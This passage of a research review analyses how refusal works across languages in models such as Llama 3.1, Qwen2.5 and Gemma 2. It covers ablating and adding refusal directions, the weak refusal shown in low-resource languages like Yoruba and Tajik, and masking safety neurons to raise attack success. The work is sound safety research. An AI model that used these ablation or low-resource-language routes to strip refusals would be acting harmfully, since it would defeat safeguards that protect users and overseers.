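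In an English-only check on Llama 3.1, the researchers tried two other harmful-minus-harmless vectors from the same model. One left refusal unchanged, and the other roughly halved it while lowering the model's score on a science test. So the result in English depends on choosing the right direction. The researchers do not report the same control for transfer between languages, although an arbitrary vector seems unlikely to reduce refusal more in German than in English.

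Adding a direction from English, German or Thai had the opposite effect, reducing compliance to nearly zero in most languages. In Gemma 2, adding the English direction reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Compliance also stayed higher in Yoruba than in the other languages when the direction came from German or Thai.

Wang and colleagues explain the Yoruba result by suggesting that refusal is hard to induce or remove where a model has no concept of safety alignment. That seems too strong, because a direction from English made Gemma 2 refuse slightly more than half of the Yoruba requests it had been answering, so the model evidently can refuse in Yoruba. A push large enough for German may be too small for Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues, who reused PolyRefuse, found that lower-resource languages needed a stronger push before Qwen2.5 reached its highest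 refusal rate.

Another limitation is that the addition test measures compliance only on harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests in English. A compliance rate of 0% in Polish is therefore evidence that the English direction can produce refusals there, but not that the model has become better at telling which Polish requests to refuse.

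Refusal directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian transferred well to other languages, even though Llama 3.1 had answered 29.2% of the Korean prompts. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly to most languages, though somewhat better in Gemma 2, the model that refused most often in Yoruba. The English direction can therefore partly control refusal in Yoruba, while the Yoruba direction has little control over refusal in English. A fully language-general arrangement would not produce this asymmetry, but a shared mechanism could if the few Yoruba refusals give only a noisy estimate of the direction.

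A separate experiment suggests that the transfer is not a product of WildGuard or machine translation. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that uses a refusal direction taken from English to protect language models against attacks. The researchers tested Llama 3 and Mistral, with and without the defence, on 100 harmful prompts in each of English, Spanish and Chinese. They classified all 1,200 responses by hand because models often refuse Spanish or Chinese prompts in English and automated judges proved unreliable. Without the defence, Mistral gave usable harmful content for 12% of the Spanish prompts, and the defence closed that gap. Llama 3 had little room to improve because it already refused the Spanish and Chinese prompts, so the positive evidence comes mainly from Mistral.

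### Parallel directions

One language's refusal direction could replace another's because the two point almost the same way. Wang and colleagues compared the refusal direction from each language with the harmful-minus-harmless vectors of other languages, at every layer and at each token position between the request and the answer. They report consistently high cosine similarities, which peaked around layer 12 in Llama 3.1, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5 and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma 2. These peaks were near the layer where the refusal direction had been found, so the match is not just a general similarity across the whole model.

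The researchers also plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. Arrows on the plots run from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones and look parallel across languages. According to a footnote, the arrows are illustrative and do not strictly connect the centres of the groups, so the cosine similarities are much better evidence than the plots.

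All three peaks are in roughly the middle of the network, where Harrasse and colleagues found that languages share the most features. Refusal may use the shared representations that pretraining creates, or the languages may share recognition of harm there, with refusal following from it. The second explanation is possible because the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide in the middle layers of Llama 3.1, according to *HARC*. The transfer tests can't exclude it, because Zhao and colleagues found that a push along either direction can make a model refuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model has to identify harm before it refuses, and they describe their own analysis as downstream of that step.

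The similarities could also help to distinguish a language-general arrangement from an English-anchored one, but Wang and colleagues only show them as heatmaps and do not test whether pairs that include English are closer than pairs such as German and Thai. Successful transfer from German to Thai is not enough to tell which arrangement a model has. Suppose that refusal depends only on the English direction, and that the German direction has a cosine of 0.8 with it. Removing the German direction would reduce the strength of the English signal by 0.8² = 64%. If the remaining 36% is too weak to trigger a refusal, the model would stop refusing in every language, even though English is the anchor.

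Wang and colleagues describe the refusal directions as approximately parallel for all the languages they plotted, including Yoruba. But Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the analysis on a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and found that the Yoruba direction diverged substantially from the English one. The larger model still complied with 61.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, against 4.9% in English. The directions might differ between the studies because of model size or the layer where each study measured them.

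### How well the models separate harmful from harmless prompts

Models refuse much less often in some languages, even though the directions are nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful and harmless prompts being less clearly separated outside English. In their plots, English prompts form two distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters are closer or overlap, and the harmful prompts that a model answers lie between the two.

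They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group, and *b* its average distance from the prompts in the other group. Its score is

*s = (b − a) / the larger of a and b*

and the silhouette score of the whole set is the average of *s*. A score near 1 means tight groups that are far apart, and 0 means that prompts are about as close to the other group as to their own.

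| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model, which supports the explanation, but Yoruba does not fit it. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, Yoruba has the second-highest score of the five languages, even though both models answer most harmful requests in Yoruba.

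This is because the silhouette score depends on how far apart the groups are relative to their spread, not on the distance alone. Suppose activations lie on a line, with two harmful English prompts at 5 and 7 and two harmless ones at 1 and 3. For the prompt at 5, *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, so *s* is 1/3. For the prompt at 7, *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, so *s* is 3/5. The harmless prompts have the same two scores, so the average is about 0.47. Now suppose that in Yoruba the harmful prompts are at 2.5 and 2.7 and the harmless ones at 2.1 and 2.3. Every distance is a tenth of the English one, so the average is still 0.47. But if the model refuses anything above 4, it will refuse both harmful English prompts and neither of the harmful Yoruba ones.

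Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, describing the harmful Yoruba prompts as compact but poorly separated. The score also seems less robust in Yoruba than in English. In the larger Qwen2.5, Ivanova measured 0.085 for Yoruba and 0.356 for English.

Even without Yoruba, the scores explain compliance poorly. In Llama 3.1, German has a lower score than Korean, yet the model answered 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 29.2% in Korean. Gemma 2 is the only model whose scores rank English first and Yoruba last, as the explanation would require. Measuring how far the harmful prompts lie along the refusal direction would probably be more informative, since refusal could depend on that distance.

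The English advantage also has more than one possible explanation. English probably dominates both stages of these models' training, but the English prompts are also the only ones that weren't translated. Awkward or mistaken translations would scatter the prompts in each group and lower the score in every other language. But the gap between English and German is 0.28 in Llama 3.1 and only 0.02 in Gemma 2, even though both models were given translations of the same prompts. Translation alone can't explain a difference that large, though the language mix or the safety training might.

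A further experiment supports the idea that a model's refusal mechanism is intact in these languages but gets too weak a signal. Wang and colleagues computed the average difference between harmful prompts that a model had answered and those it had refused, then shifted the answered prompts towards the refused ones. With this shift, Llama 3.1 refused all the German, Russian and Thai prompts it had previously answered, and all but 21.3% of the Korean ones. Qwen2.5 still answered 11.8% to 25.0% of the prompts it had previously answered, depending on the language. Some of these percentages must come from small numbers, because 3.5% of the German test set is only 20 prompts. The experiment did not include Yoruba, so it is unclear whether the same shift would work where refusal is rare.

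### Does transfer mean that refusal is universal?

Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal seems "fundamentally language-independent". One reason for caution is that they filtered out harmful prompts that a model was more likely to answer than refuse, as measured by a refusal score. The score uses the probability that the model's answer would start with a token typical of refusals, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. It is the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability of all other tokens. A combined probability of 70% for typical refusal tokens gives a score of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, while 40% gives log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41. The cut-off was zero, so a harmful prompt stayed in only if these tokens had a combined probability of at least 50%.

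The filter helps to isolate refusal, but it limits what the similarity between the directions can show. When Llama 3.1 refuses in Korean, it seems to do so in much the same way as in English, but the directions contain no information about the Korean prompts it leaned towards answering. In Yoruba, the same model answered 82.9% of the test prompts, so the prompts that passed the filter were probably an unusual minority. This limitation matters less for the transfer tests, because the 572 test prompts included many that the models had been answering, and adding the direction turned most of those answers into refusals.

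The filter may also have missed some refusals, because it looked for only one or two opening tokens in each language. If a model refused a Korean prompt in English, its reply would not start with the Korean tokens. For Llama 3.1, the typical refusal token in Yoruba was "I", the same as in English. This could be the start of a Yoruba word, or Llama 3.1 could be refusing Yoruba prompts in English.

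Every prompt outside English was a translation, which is a more serious problem for the claim that the directions are parallel. The harmful and harmless collections differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm, and translation carries those differences into every language. Two languages with unrelated refusal signals could therefore have similar harmful-minus-harmless vectors. For example, if the refusal signals are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the same topic difference, (0, 0, 2), is added to both, the vectors become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and their cosine is 4 / 5 = 0.8. In this example, however, removing one language's vector would not affect refusal in the other. In the transfer tests it did, so topic and phrasing can't be the whole explanation, although they may have raised the cosines.

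The translations also vary in quality. Wang and colleagues translated the test prompts back into English and scored how close the meaning was to the original, with 100 as a perfect match. Dutch got 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. A prompt can keep its meaning when translated back and still be unnatural. The German version of the campaign request is a fragment that begins, in effect, "to start a campaign", rather than a command. The Korean version reads as a statement that someone is making one. Speakers of these languages would not normally phrase a request this way. Gemma 2 refused both, but less direct wording could affect the results for other prompts. For this reason, *Minionese* treats translationese, the stilted language that translation tends to produce, as a separate variable. Requests written by native speakers could also cover local harms missing from English collections.

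Wang and colleagues write that transfer of the refusal direction may depend on how well each language is represented in the pretraining corpus, and that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, is poorly suited to testing this. Ivanova, who extended the tests to more languages, including Bashkir and Tajik, argues that Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, since Polish and Thai have far more text and tools. Yoruba is also the only language in which the models mostly fail to refuse. With one such case, we cannot tell whether its direction transfers badly because pretraining data is scarce or because safety training is weak.

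Other evidence suggests that directions can transfer between languages without help from safety training. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) looked for directions that represent negation. In one example, removing negation changed a model's English translation of a Chinese sentence so that someone unwilling to join a discussion now wanted to join it. Directions from one language worked in others, with average transfer rates of 80.0% to 95.1% for adding negation and 79.7% to 94.7% for removing it, depending on the model.

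Models presumably learn negation mostly in pretraining, because it is part of ordinary language. If directions for negation transfer this well, then transfer is not unique to refusal, and developers need not have taught the models to refuse in each language separately. English safety examples could link refusal to a representation of harm that several languages already share. The language mix would then matter mainly by determining which languages have enough text to share that representation. The results for German, Thai and Yoruba are consistent with this explanation, but none of these experiments compared a model before and after safety training.

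### The English–Chinese models

Yi could have been a useful test of the effect of language mix, because 01.AI pretrained it on English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues included it only in the test of the English direction, not in the comparison of directions or the tests that started with German, Chinese or Thai. They report that removing the English direction substantially increased compliance in all the models they evaluated, and they do not single Yi out as an exception. Yi is absent from their tables of compliance rates and silhouette scores.

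Yi shows no sign of behaving differently, but this test would probably have missed it if Yi's refusals depended on a Chinese direction. The English direction would still work as long as the two were similar. A useful test would compare how well directions from English and Chinese transfer to languages such as Thai and Arabic. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret because 01.AI has not disclosed the split between English and Chinese in Yi's pretraining data.

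*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal directions transferred from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English in LLaDA, another model pretrained mainly on English, Chinese and program code. LLaDA is a masked diffusion model, so it starts with a blank answer and fills in words over several rounds, while most language models write from left to right. The paper suggests that the two languages share the representations behind refusal. Because the test covered only two languages, both prominent in the training data, it again leaves open whether one of them is the anchor. A Chinese-dominant model such as Baichuan 2 would make a clearer test, particularly if its safety examples were mostly in English.

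## Refusal directions in languages with little training data

Wang and colleagues tested only one language with little training text, Yoruba, and two studies from 2026 add seven more. Ivanova found that the English direction still controls refusal in languages with little text, but that directions computed from the languages with the least text work poorly. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no resemblance between the English direction and those of four African languages, with one exception.

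### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova translated the PolyRefuse prompts into Belarusian, a Slavic language close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, the form of Persian spoken in Tajikistan. All three use the Cyrillic alphabet. The experiments used only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

The table's resource classes run from 0 to 5 and reflect how much text and how many language tools exist for each language in general, not its share of Qwen2.5's corpus. Belarusian is in the same class as Thai, and only Bashkir and Tajik rank below Yoruba.

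| Language | Resource class | Compliance rate | After removing the English direction | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | – | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.065 |

The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups, falls as compliance rises, except that Bashkir and Tajik are in reverse order. The pattern is much less consistent in the smaller Qwen2.5, where Yoruba scored higher than German.

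Adding the English direction almost ended compliance in Belarusian and cut it by about 53% in both Bashkir (from 0.88 to 0.41) and Tajik (from 0.92 to 0.43). Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik, but compliance remained highest there only because it started higher. Yoruba compliance in Gemma 2 also fell by about half.

Some compliant answers are harmless or confused. In Belarusian, the model complied with 24% of the harmful prompts, but only 16% of its answers counted as successful attacks. Translation may add to the confusion. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the prompts, and is least confident in the Bashkir ones. Two of the three Bashkir examples in the paper use a verbal noun, roughly "the creation of a campaign", where the Belarusian and Tajik versions use a command.

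### Measuring transfer when a model already complies

Removing a refusal direction can only turn refusals into answers, so there is little room for change in a language where the model refuses almost nothing. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the available room each direction uses up:

*normalised effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)*

A value of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, and 0 means that the rate did not change. When Ivanova removed the English direction, Belarusian compliance rose from 0.24 to 0.99 (cut to two decimals), which gives

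*(0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.75 / 0.76 = 0.99*

Raw compliance rates after a direction is removed can be misleading because they don't show how often the model complied before. When Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, compliance in Belarusian rose from 24.7% to 71.9%, a normalised effect of 0.63. Compliance in Tajik was higher, at 92.0%, but it had been 92.0% before the removal, so the normalised effect was zero.

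| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The model refused about 46 of the 572 harmful Tajik prompts, and only about 5 after Ivanova removed the English direction. So the few refusals in Tajik depend on a direction found in English, while the direction found in Tajik has no effect on them. This is strong evidence against a language-bound arrangement, in which each language's own direction should work best in that language. The result is consistent with either an English-anchored arrangement or a language-general one in which Tajik prompts give a very poor estimate of the shared direction.

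The Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian, so Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction also reduced English refusals by 30%, but this is less impressive because Wang and colleagues reduced them by almost half when they removed an arbitrary harmful-minus-harmless vector from Llama 3.1. Without a similar control in Belarusian, we can't tell how much of the 0.63 is specific to refusal.

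Normalising also magnifies noise in languages where the model already refuses few prompts. A single Tajik prompt changes the normalised effect by about 0.02, more than ten times as much as an English one. Removing the Belarusian direction has an effect of 0.13 in Bashkir, but the true effect could easily be zero, because the 95% interval for compliance after removal (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the rate before removal.

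The −1.30 for Bashkir, however, reflects a sizeable drop in compliance rather than noise. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered Bashkir compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%, adding about 90 refusals. Ivanova treats this as the absence of an effect, but removing a refusal direction should raise compliance. One possibility is that removing the vector damaged the model's Bashkir and the judge mistook garbled answers for refusals.

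The directions may be poor because there were too few refusals to compute them from. In the version of PolyRefuse used by Aziz and colleagues, each language has 260 harmful prompts for computing directions. If Qwen2.5 refused the Tajik prompts at the test rate of 8%, it would refuse only about 21 of them, far fewer than the 128 that Wang and colleagues averaged. Ivanova follows their filtering procedure but does not report how many Tajik or Bashkir prompts were left after filtering.

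The measured similarity between refusal directions also depends on the layer. Ivanova compared directions at layer 30, where the English one had been found, and the Bashkir direction there was almost at a right angle to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. Across the whole network, the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. A search over every layer and five token positions will produce some high values by chance, but these results are still a reason not to read too much into a right angle at one layer.

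### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong and colleagues started with Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrote each prompt to suit local usage. Every harmful prompt therefore has a literal and a culturally adapted version. Some adaptations are slight. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changes.

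For each language, the researchers computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at the last token of the prompt in layer 16. They did this in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then calculated how much of the English direction was present in the other language's direction:

*retained component = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction)*

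The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, as in the cosine. For Swahili in Llama, the fraction is 4.73/17.32, so the retained component is 27%.

The cosine for the same pair is 0.46. The two figures differ because the retained component also depends on length:

*retained component = cosine × (length of other direction / length of English direction)*

Dividing 0.273 by 0.463 shows that the Swahili vector was 59% as long as the English one. The difference in length alone would have reduced the retained share to 59%, and the difference in angle alone would have reduced it to 46%. Together they reduced it to 27%. The shorter length reflects a smaller gap between harmful and harmless prompts in Swahili.

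The table gives the cosine and then the retained component for the literal prompts.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.07; 2.1% | −0.02; −0.6% | −0.15; −7.4% | 0.08; 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.15; −7.4% | −0.03; −1.6% | 0.46; 27.3% | 0.12; 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.04; −1.2% | 0.03; 1.0% | −0.02; −1.1% | 0.14; 8.6% |

The same division for all 12 pairs gives directions between 28% and 60% as long as the English one. Even if they were perfectly parallel to the English direction, they would retain at most 60% of it, so the headline finding that most pairs retain less than 10% makes the difference in angle look larger than it is. Still, outside the Llama–Swahili pair, the cosines are so close to zero that angle accounts for most of the loss. The small positive values for Twi are weak evidence of a shared signal because negative values of the same size also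 occur.

Cultural adaptation made little difference, changing the retained component by at most 3.2 percentage points. For Swahili in Llama, the adapted prompts retained slightly more than the literal ones. Within each language, the literal and adapted directions had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996, partly because both calculations subtract the same harmless average. If local ways of expressing harm were the main obstacle, the literal translations should have come much closer to English than the adapted ones, but they did not.

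### Why the directions look parallel in one study and perpendicular in another

Scarce training text can't be the whole explanation. Aziz and colleagues tested Swahili and Amharic in the same Llama and Qwen2.5 models, and a direction from high-resource languages still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their prompts were translations of the same English originals, whereas Oppong and colleagues used different sources of harmless prompts depending on the language. The English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Hausa and Swahili prompts from a multilingual collection of instructions, and the Twi prompts from a corpus of translated text, whose entries aren't necessarily requests.

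Each subtraction therefore includes the difference between two collections as well as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose that harm moves activations along the same axis in English and Twi, by 3 in English and by 1 in Twi, and that the mismatch between collections adds 4 along a different axis in each language. The vectors are then (3, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 4). Their cosine is 3 / (5 × 4.12) = 0.15 and the retained component is 3 / 25 = 12%, even though harm has the same direction in both languages. Translated prompts, by contrast, can raise the cosines because they share topics and phrasing. The true similarity could be well above the figures of Oppong and colleagues and somewhat below those of Wang and colleagues.

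Oppong and colleagues also used layer 16 in every model. Aziz and colleagues found that removing a direction weakened refusal most at layer 10 in Llama 3.1, so layer 16 may be too late for that model. But the choice of layer is a poor explanation for the near-zero cosines in Qwen2.5, where the most effective layer was 15.

Another difference is that Oppong and colleagues did not filter the harmful prompts by whether the model refused them. Aziz and colleagues report that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic, while Qwen2.5 refused 22.9% and 4.4%, so the unfiltered averages probably contain little of any refusal signal. Of these four model-language pairs, Llama with Swahili has the highest refusal rate and is also the only one with a substantial cosine.

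The models' tokenizers break Amharic script into many small pieces. Native speakers who read the answers found strings of non-words from Mistral and a reply in Chinese from Qwen2.5. If a model can barely process the request, its activation at the last token may be weak evidence about safety in Amharic.

The most important difference is that Oppong and colleagues did not test how adding or removing a direction affects refusal, and they describe their evidence as correlational. This matters because, in Ivanova's results, the Bashkir direction was at a right angle to the English one, yet removing the English direction eliminated 81% of the remaining Bashkir refusals. The low cosines for Hausa and Twi therefore do not show that those languages have their own refusal mechanisms, or that prompts in them cannot engage the English one.

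Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the harmful requests but fail to connect them to refusal. One of their examples is Mistral's answer to a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods. In the main text, they call the answer coherent and write that the model clearly understood. In the note under the example, however, they write that it failed to understand the literal version and had limited understanding of the adapted one. We therefore can't tell from this example whether the model failed to understand the request or understood it and failed to refuse.

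Their behavioural measure is also limited because it counts only standard refusal phrases on a fixed list. The average probability that a model would produce one was about 1%. Averaged over models, it was 0.22% for literal Swahili prompts and 3.57% for Hausa ones, even though the native speakers singled out Llama's refusals in Swahili as comparatively good.

### Direct exposure or help from a relative

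Belarusian is closely related to Russian, and Tajik to Persian. Russian and Persian have far more text, but only Belarusian seems to benefit from its relative. Aziz and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 refused 86.4% of harmful prompts in Russian and 67.0% in Persian. In Ivanova's tests, the larger Qwen2.5 refused 75.3% in Belarusian and 8.0% in Tajik. The refusal rate was therefore about 11 percentage points lower in Belarusian than in Russian, and 59 points lower in Tajik than in Persian. The two studies used different judges and model sizes, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

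Qwen2.5 probably did not learn to refuse in Belarusian from Belarusian text alone. Pilinka, Kliujeŭ and colleagues (2026), in *ReMova*, tested how well small models translate from English into Belarusian, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 3.6, against 22.9 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Pilinka and colleagues call the Qwen result essentially non-functional and attribute it to limited exposure to Belarusian in pretraining. A larger model from the same family nevertheless refuses three-quarters of harmful Belarusian requests, and its knowledge of Russian is the most obvious source of help. (Reading Belarusian is easier than writing it, and the larger model may know the language better, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

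Tajik's linguistic closeness to Persian should give it a similar advantage. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* describes formal Tajik and the Persian of Iran and Afghanistan as highly intelligible to each other's speakers. But Persian uses a form of the Arabic script that often leaves out vowels, while Tajik writes them out in Cyrillic. The two will therefore share almost no tokens.

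Other research suggests that this difference in script hurts performance. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual pretraining, found that training on one language tends to help another more when the two share a script or a language family. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) cites several studies in which performance across languages correlated more with similarity of script than with linguistic similarity. *Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation by Arnob and Mahi in which almost all open multilingual models performed very poorly on Tajik script, with BLEU scores as low as 1.0.

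A shared alphabet is not enough for refusal to carry over from Russian, though. Bashkir and Tajik both use Cyrillic, and Bashkir has many Russian loanwords, yet Qwen2.5 answered about nine in ten harmful requests in each. Belarusian shares its script, grammar and much of its vocabulary with Russian, but it also has more text of its own than Bashkir or Tajik. We therefore can't tell from Ivanova's three languages whether refusal in Belarusian depends on its similarity to Russian or on the model's direct exposure to Belarusian.

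Direct exposure to Tajik is low. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) notes that open models rarely list it as a supported language. In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) found that the Qwen2.5 tokenizer averages 2.86 tokens per Tajik word and 1.75 per English word, and they treat a high count as a sign that a language was poorly represented in pretraining. Better tokenization alone would not fix this. *Saidzoda-Tajik-EmbeddingGemma-300M* (2026) reports that the original version of a small text-retrieval model scored 69.8 in Tajik and 98.6 in Russian on the same test, even though its vocabulary covers every Tajik letter.

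If the model's refusals in Belarusian do depend on what it learned from Russian, a language's own share of the pretraining corpus is a poor predictor of how safely the model behaves in that language, and researchers would also need to count text in languages that the model can connect to it. They could test the connection for Tajik by converting Ivanova's prompts into Persian script and rerunning them. A refusal rate close to the Persian one would mean that the alphabet, rather than Tajik vocabulary or grammar, keeps the model from using what it learned in Persian.

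## Safety neurons shared with English in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1

A refusal direction is spread over the whole residual stream, so finding one does not reveal which parts of the model produce it. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in the 8-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They conclude that other languages rely on safety neurons shared with English, which would make safety in these models English-anchored. Their experiments show that the shared neurons matter, but leave much of the effect on refusal unexplained and do not test whether another language could take the place of English.

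### How the neurons were found

Definitions of "neuron" vary in this research. Zhang and colleagues use it for a single row of the query, key or value matrix in a layer, or a single column of the output matrix. These four matrices make up the attention step: the first three determine which earlier tokens the model draws on and what it takes from them, and the fourth writes the result to the residual stream. They left out the feed-forward step because they were interested in how information moves through the model, not how it retrieves facts. Llama 3.1 has about 10,000 attention neurons in each layer.

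To score a neuron, they switched it off and measured how far the model's output vector moved:

*importance = average length of (output vector − output vector with the neuron switched off)*

A neuron can score highly because the model needs it for something other than safety, perhaps grammar. The researchers therefore scored every neuron twice in each language, once on 802 jailbreak requests paired with refusals and once on 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. In each layer, they took the top 3% of neurons on the jailbreak set and discarded any that were also in the top 3% on the ordinary set. They call the remaining neurons the safety neurons of that language.

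Few neurons survived, because the two lists were more than 90% the same. Both lists have the same length, so the share left over is

*3% × (1 − overlap)*

In a layer of 10,000 neurons, each list has 300 entries, so a 90% overlap leaves 30 neurons outside the overlap, or 0.3% of the layer. For Llama 3.1, the overlap was 94.8% in English and 91.0% in Bengali, which would leave about 16 and 27 neurons in a layer of that size.

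By the overlap figures, Bengali has about 1.7 times as many safety neurons as English, even though Llama 3.1 is far less safe in Bengali. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding, in the same paper, that languages with more safety neurons have lower attack success rates. They suggest that other languages are less safe than English because they have too few of these neurons. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the number of safety neurons is poor evidence for why a language is unsafe.

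The subtraction may also discard neurons that refusal depends on. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) that the key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap significantly but need different activation patterns for each. A neuron that serves both purposes would probably rank highly on both lists, so the subtraction would remove it.

Zhang and colleagues count a language's safety neurons as shared if they are also safety neurons in English. They treat the rest as specific to that language, even if several other languages have them too.

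### Switching the neurons off

The researchers masked these neurons, switching them off while the model answered, and measured attack success on two multilingual sets of harmful requests, AdvBench-x and MultiJail. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. The requests were in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali.

| Model and benchmark | All safety neurons masked (average of all languages) | Only shared neurons masked (average without English) |
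|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AdvBench-x | 15.6% → 41.5% (+25.9 points) | 18.1% → 27.6% (+9.5) |
| Llama 3.1, AdvBench-x | 30.2% → 67.0% (+36.8) | 34.3% → 40.7% (+6.4) |
| Qwen3, MultiJail | 19.9% → 52.4% (+32.6) | 22.1% → 34.0% (+11.9) |
| Llama 3.1, MultiJail | 31.5% → 67.5% (+36.0) | 35.1% → 40.7% (+5.7) |

Masking an equal number of random neurons never changed attack success by more than 3 points, so both sets contain neurons that matter for refusal. But in the paper's table for Llama 3.1, masking all safety neurons raised attack success about six times as much as masking only the shared ones, although the paper describes the two effects as comparable.

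The two columns cover different languages, so part of the gap could come from English. A simple bound shows how much. Before masking, Llama 3.1 complied with 5.6% of the English requests in AdvBench-x. Suppose masking raised that to 100%, an increase of 94.4 points. To reach the reported average over seven languages, the other six would still need an average increase of

*(7 × 36.8 − 94.4) / 6 = 27 points*

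In Llama 3.1, masking the shared neurons produced an effect of 6.4 points, less than a quarter of the full effect. In Qwen3, masking them produced an effect of 9.5 points, compared with a calculated full effect of at least 13.6. The shared neurons could therefore account for most of the effect in Qwen3, but not in Llama 3.1.

The damage from masking may not add up neuron by neuron, so the rest is not necessarily due to language-specific neurons. In an earlier study, *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off increasing numbers of safety neurons and found that harmful answers jumped suddenly, at about 0.3% of neurons in Llama 2 and 0.15% in Llama 3. If masking the shared neurons alone stops short of such a threshold, refusal could survive even though those neurons are as important as the others.

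Zhang and colleagues masked neither the language-specific neurons alone nor a random subset of the safety neurons as large as the shared subset, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. They describe the language-specific neurons as handling surface features of the language, but the masking results do not directly support this. Language-specific neurons may still play a substantial role, particularly in Llama 3.1.

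In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) masked language-specific neurons separately from those shared with English in Qwen3-VL, a version of Qwen3 that also accepts images. They looked for safety neurons in the feed-forward layers and kept those that responded to harm in both text and images. Masking the neurons shared with English raised attack success across ten languages by 19.7 points when the harm was mainly in the image and by 31.4 points when it was mainly in the text. Masking the remaining safety neurons raised it by only 4.1 and 6.9 points.

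This result supports the English-anchored reading more strongly than anything in the attention study. Losing the remaining neurons did little harm, and these include any that French and German share with each other but not with English. However, the text does not include the size of either set. If the shared set was much larger, its bigger effect would be less surprising.

### Training the English neurons

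Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve safety by training only the English safety neurons, and they added Gemma 2 to the models tested. They trained on the 802 English jailbreak requests with safe answers, plus translations of both. In two comparisons, they either trained random neurons on the same multilingual data or used only the English data. The table gives attack success on AdvBench-x, then on MultiJail.

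| Training | Gemma 2 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8%; 10.9% | 15.6%; 19.9% | 30.2%; 31.5% |
| English safety neurons, multilingual data | 0.3%; 1.6% | 1.1%; 8.8% | 0.2%; 2.2% |
| Random neurons, multilingual data | 1.5%; 5.1% | 9.6%; 19.5% | 5.2%; 13.1% |
| English data only | 42.9%; 23.5% | 12.2%; 21.7% | 7.2%; 11.0% |

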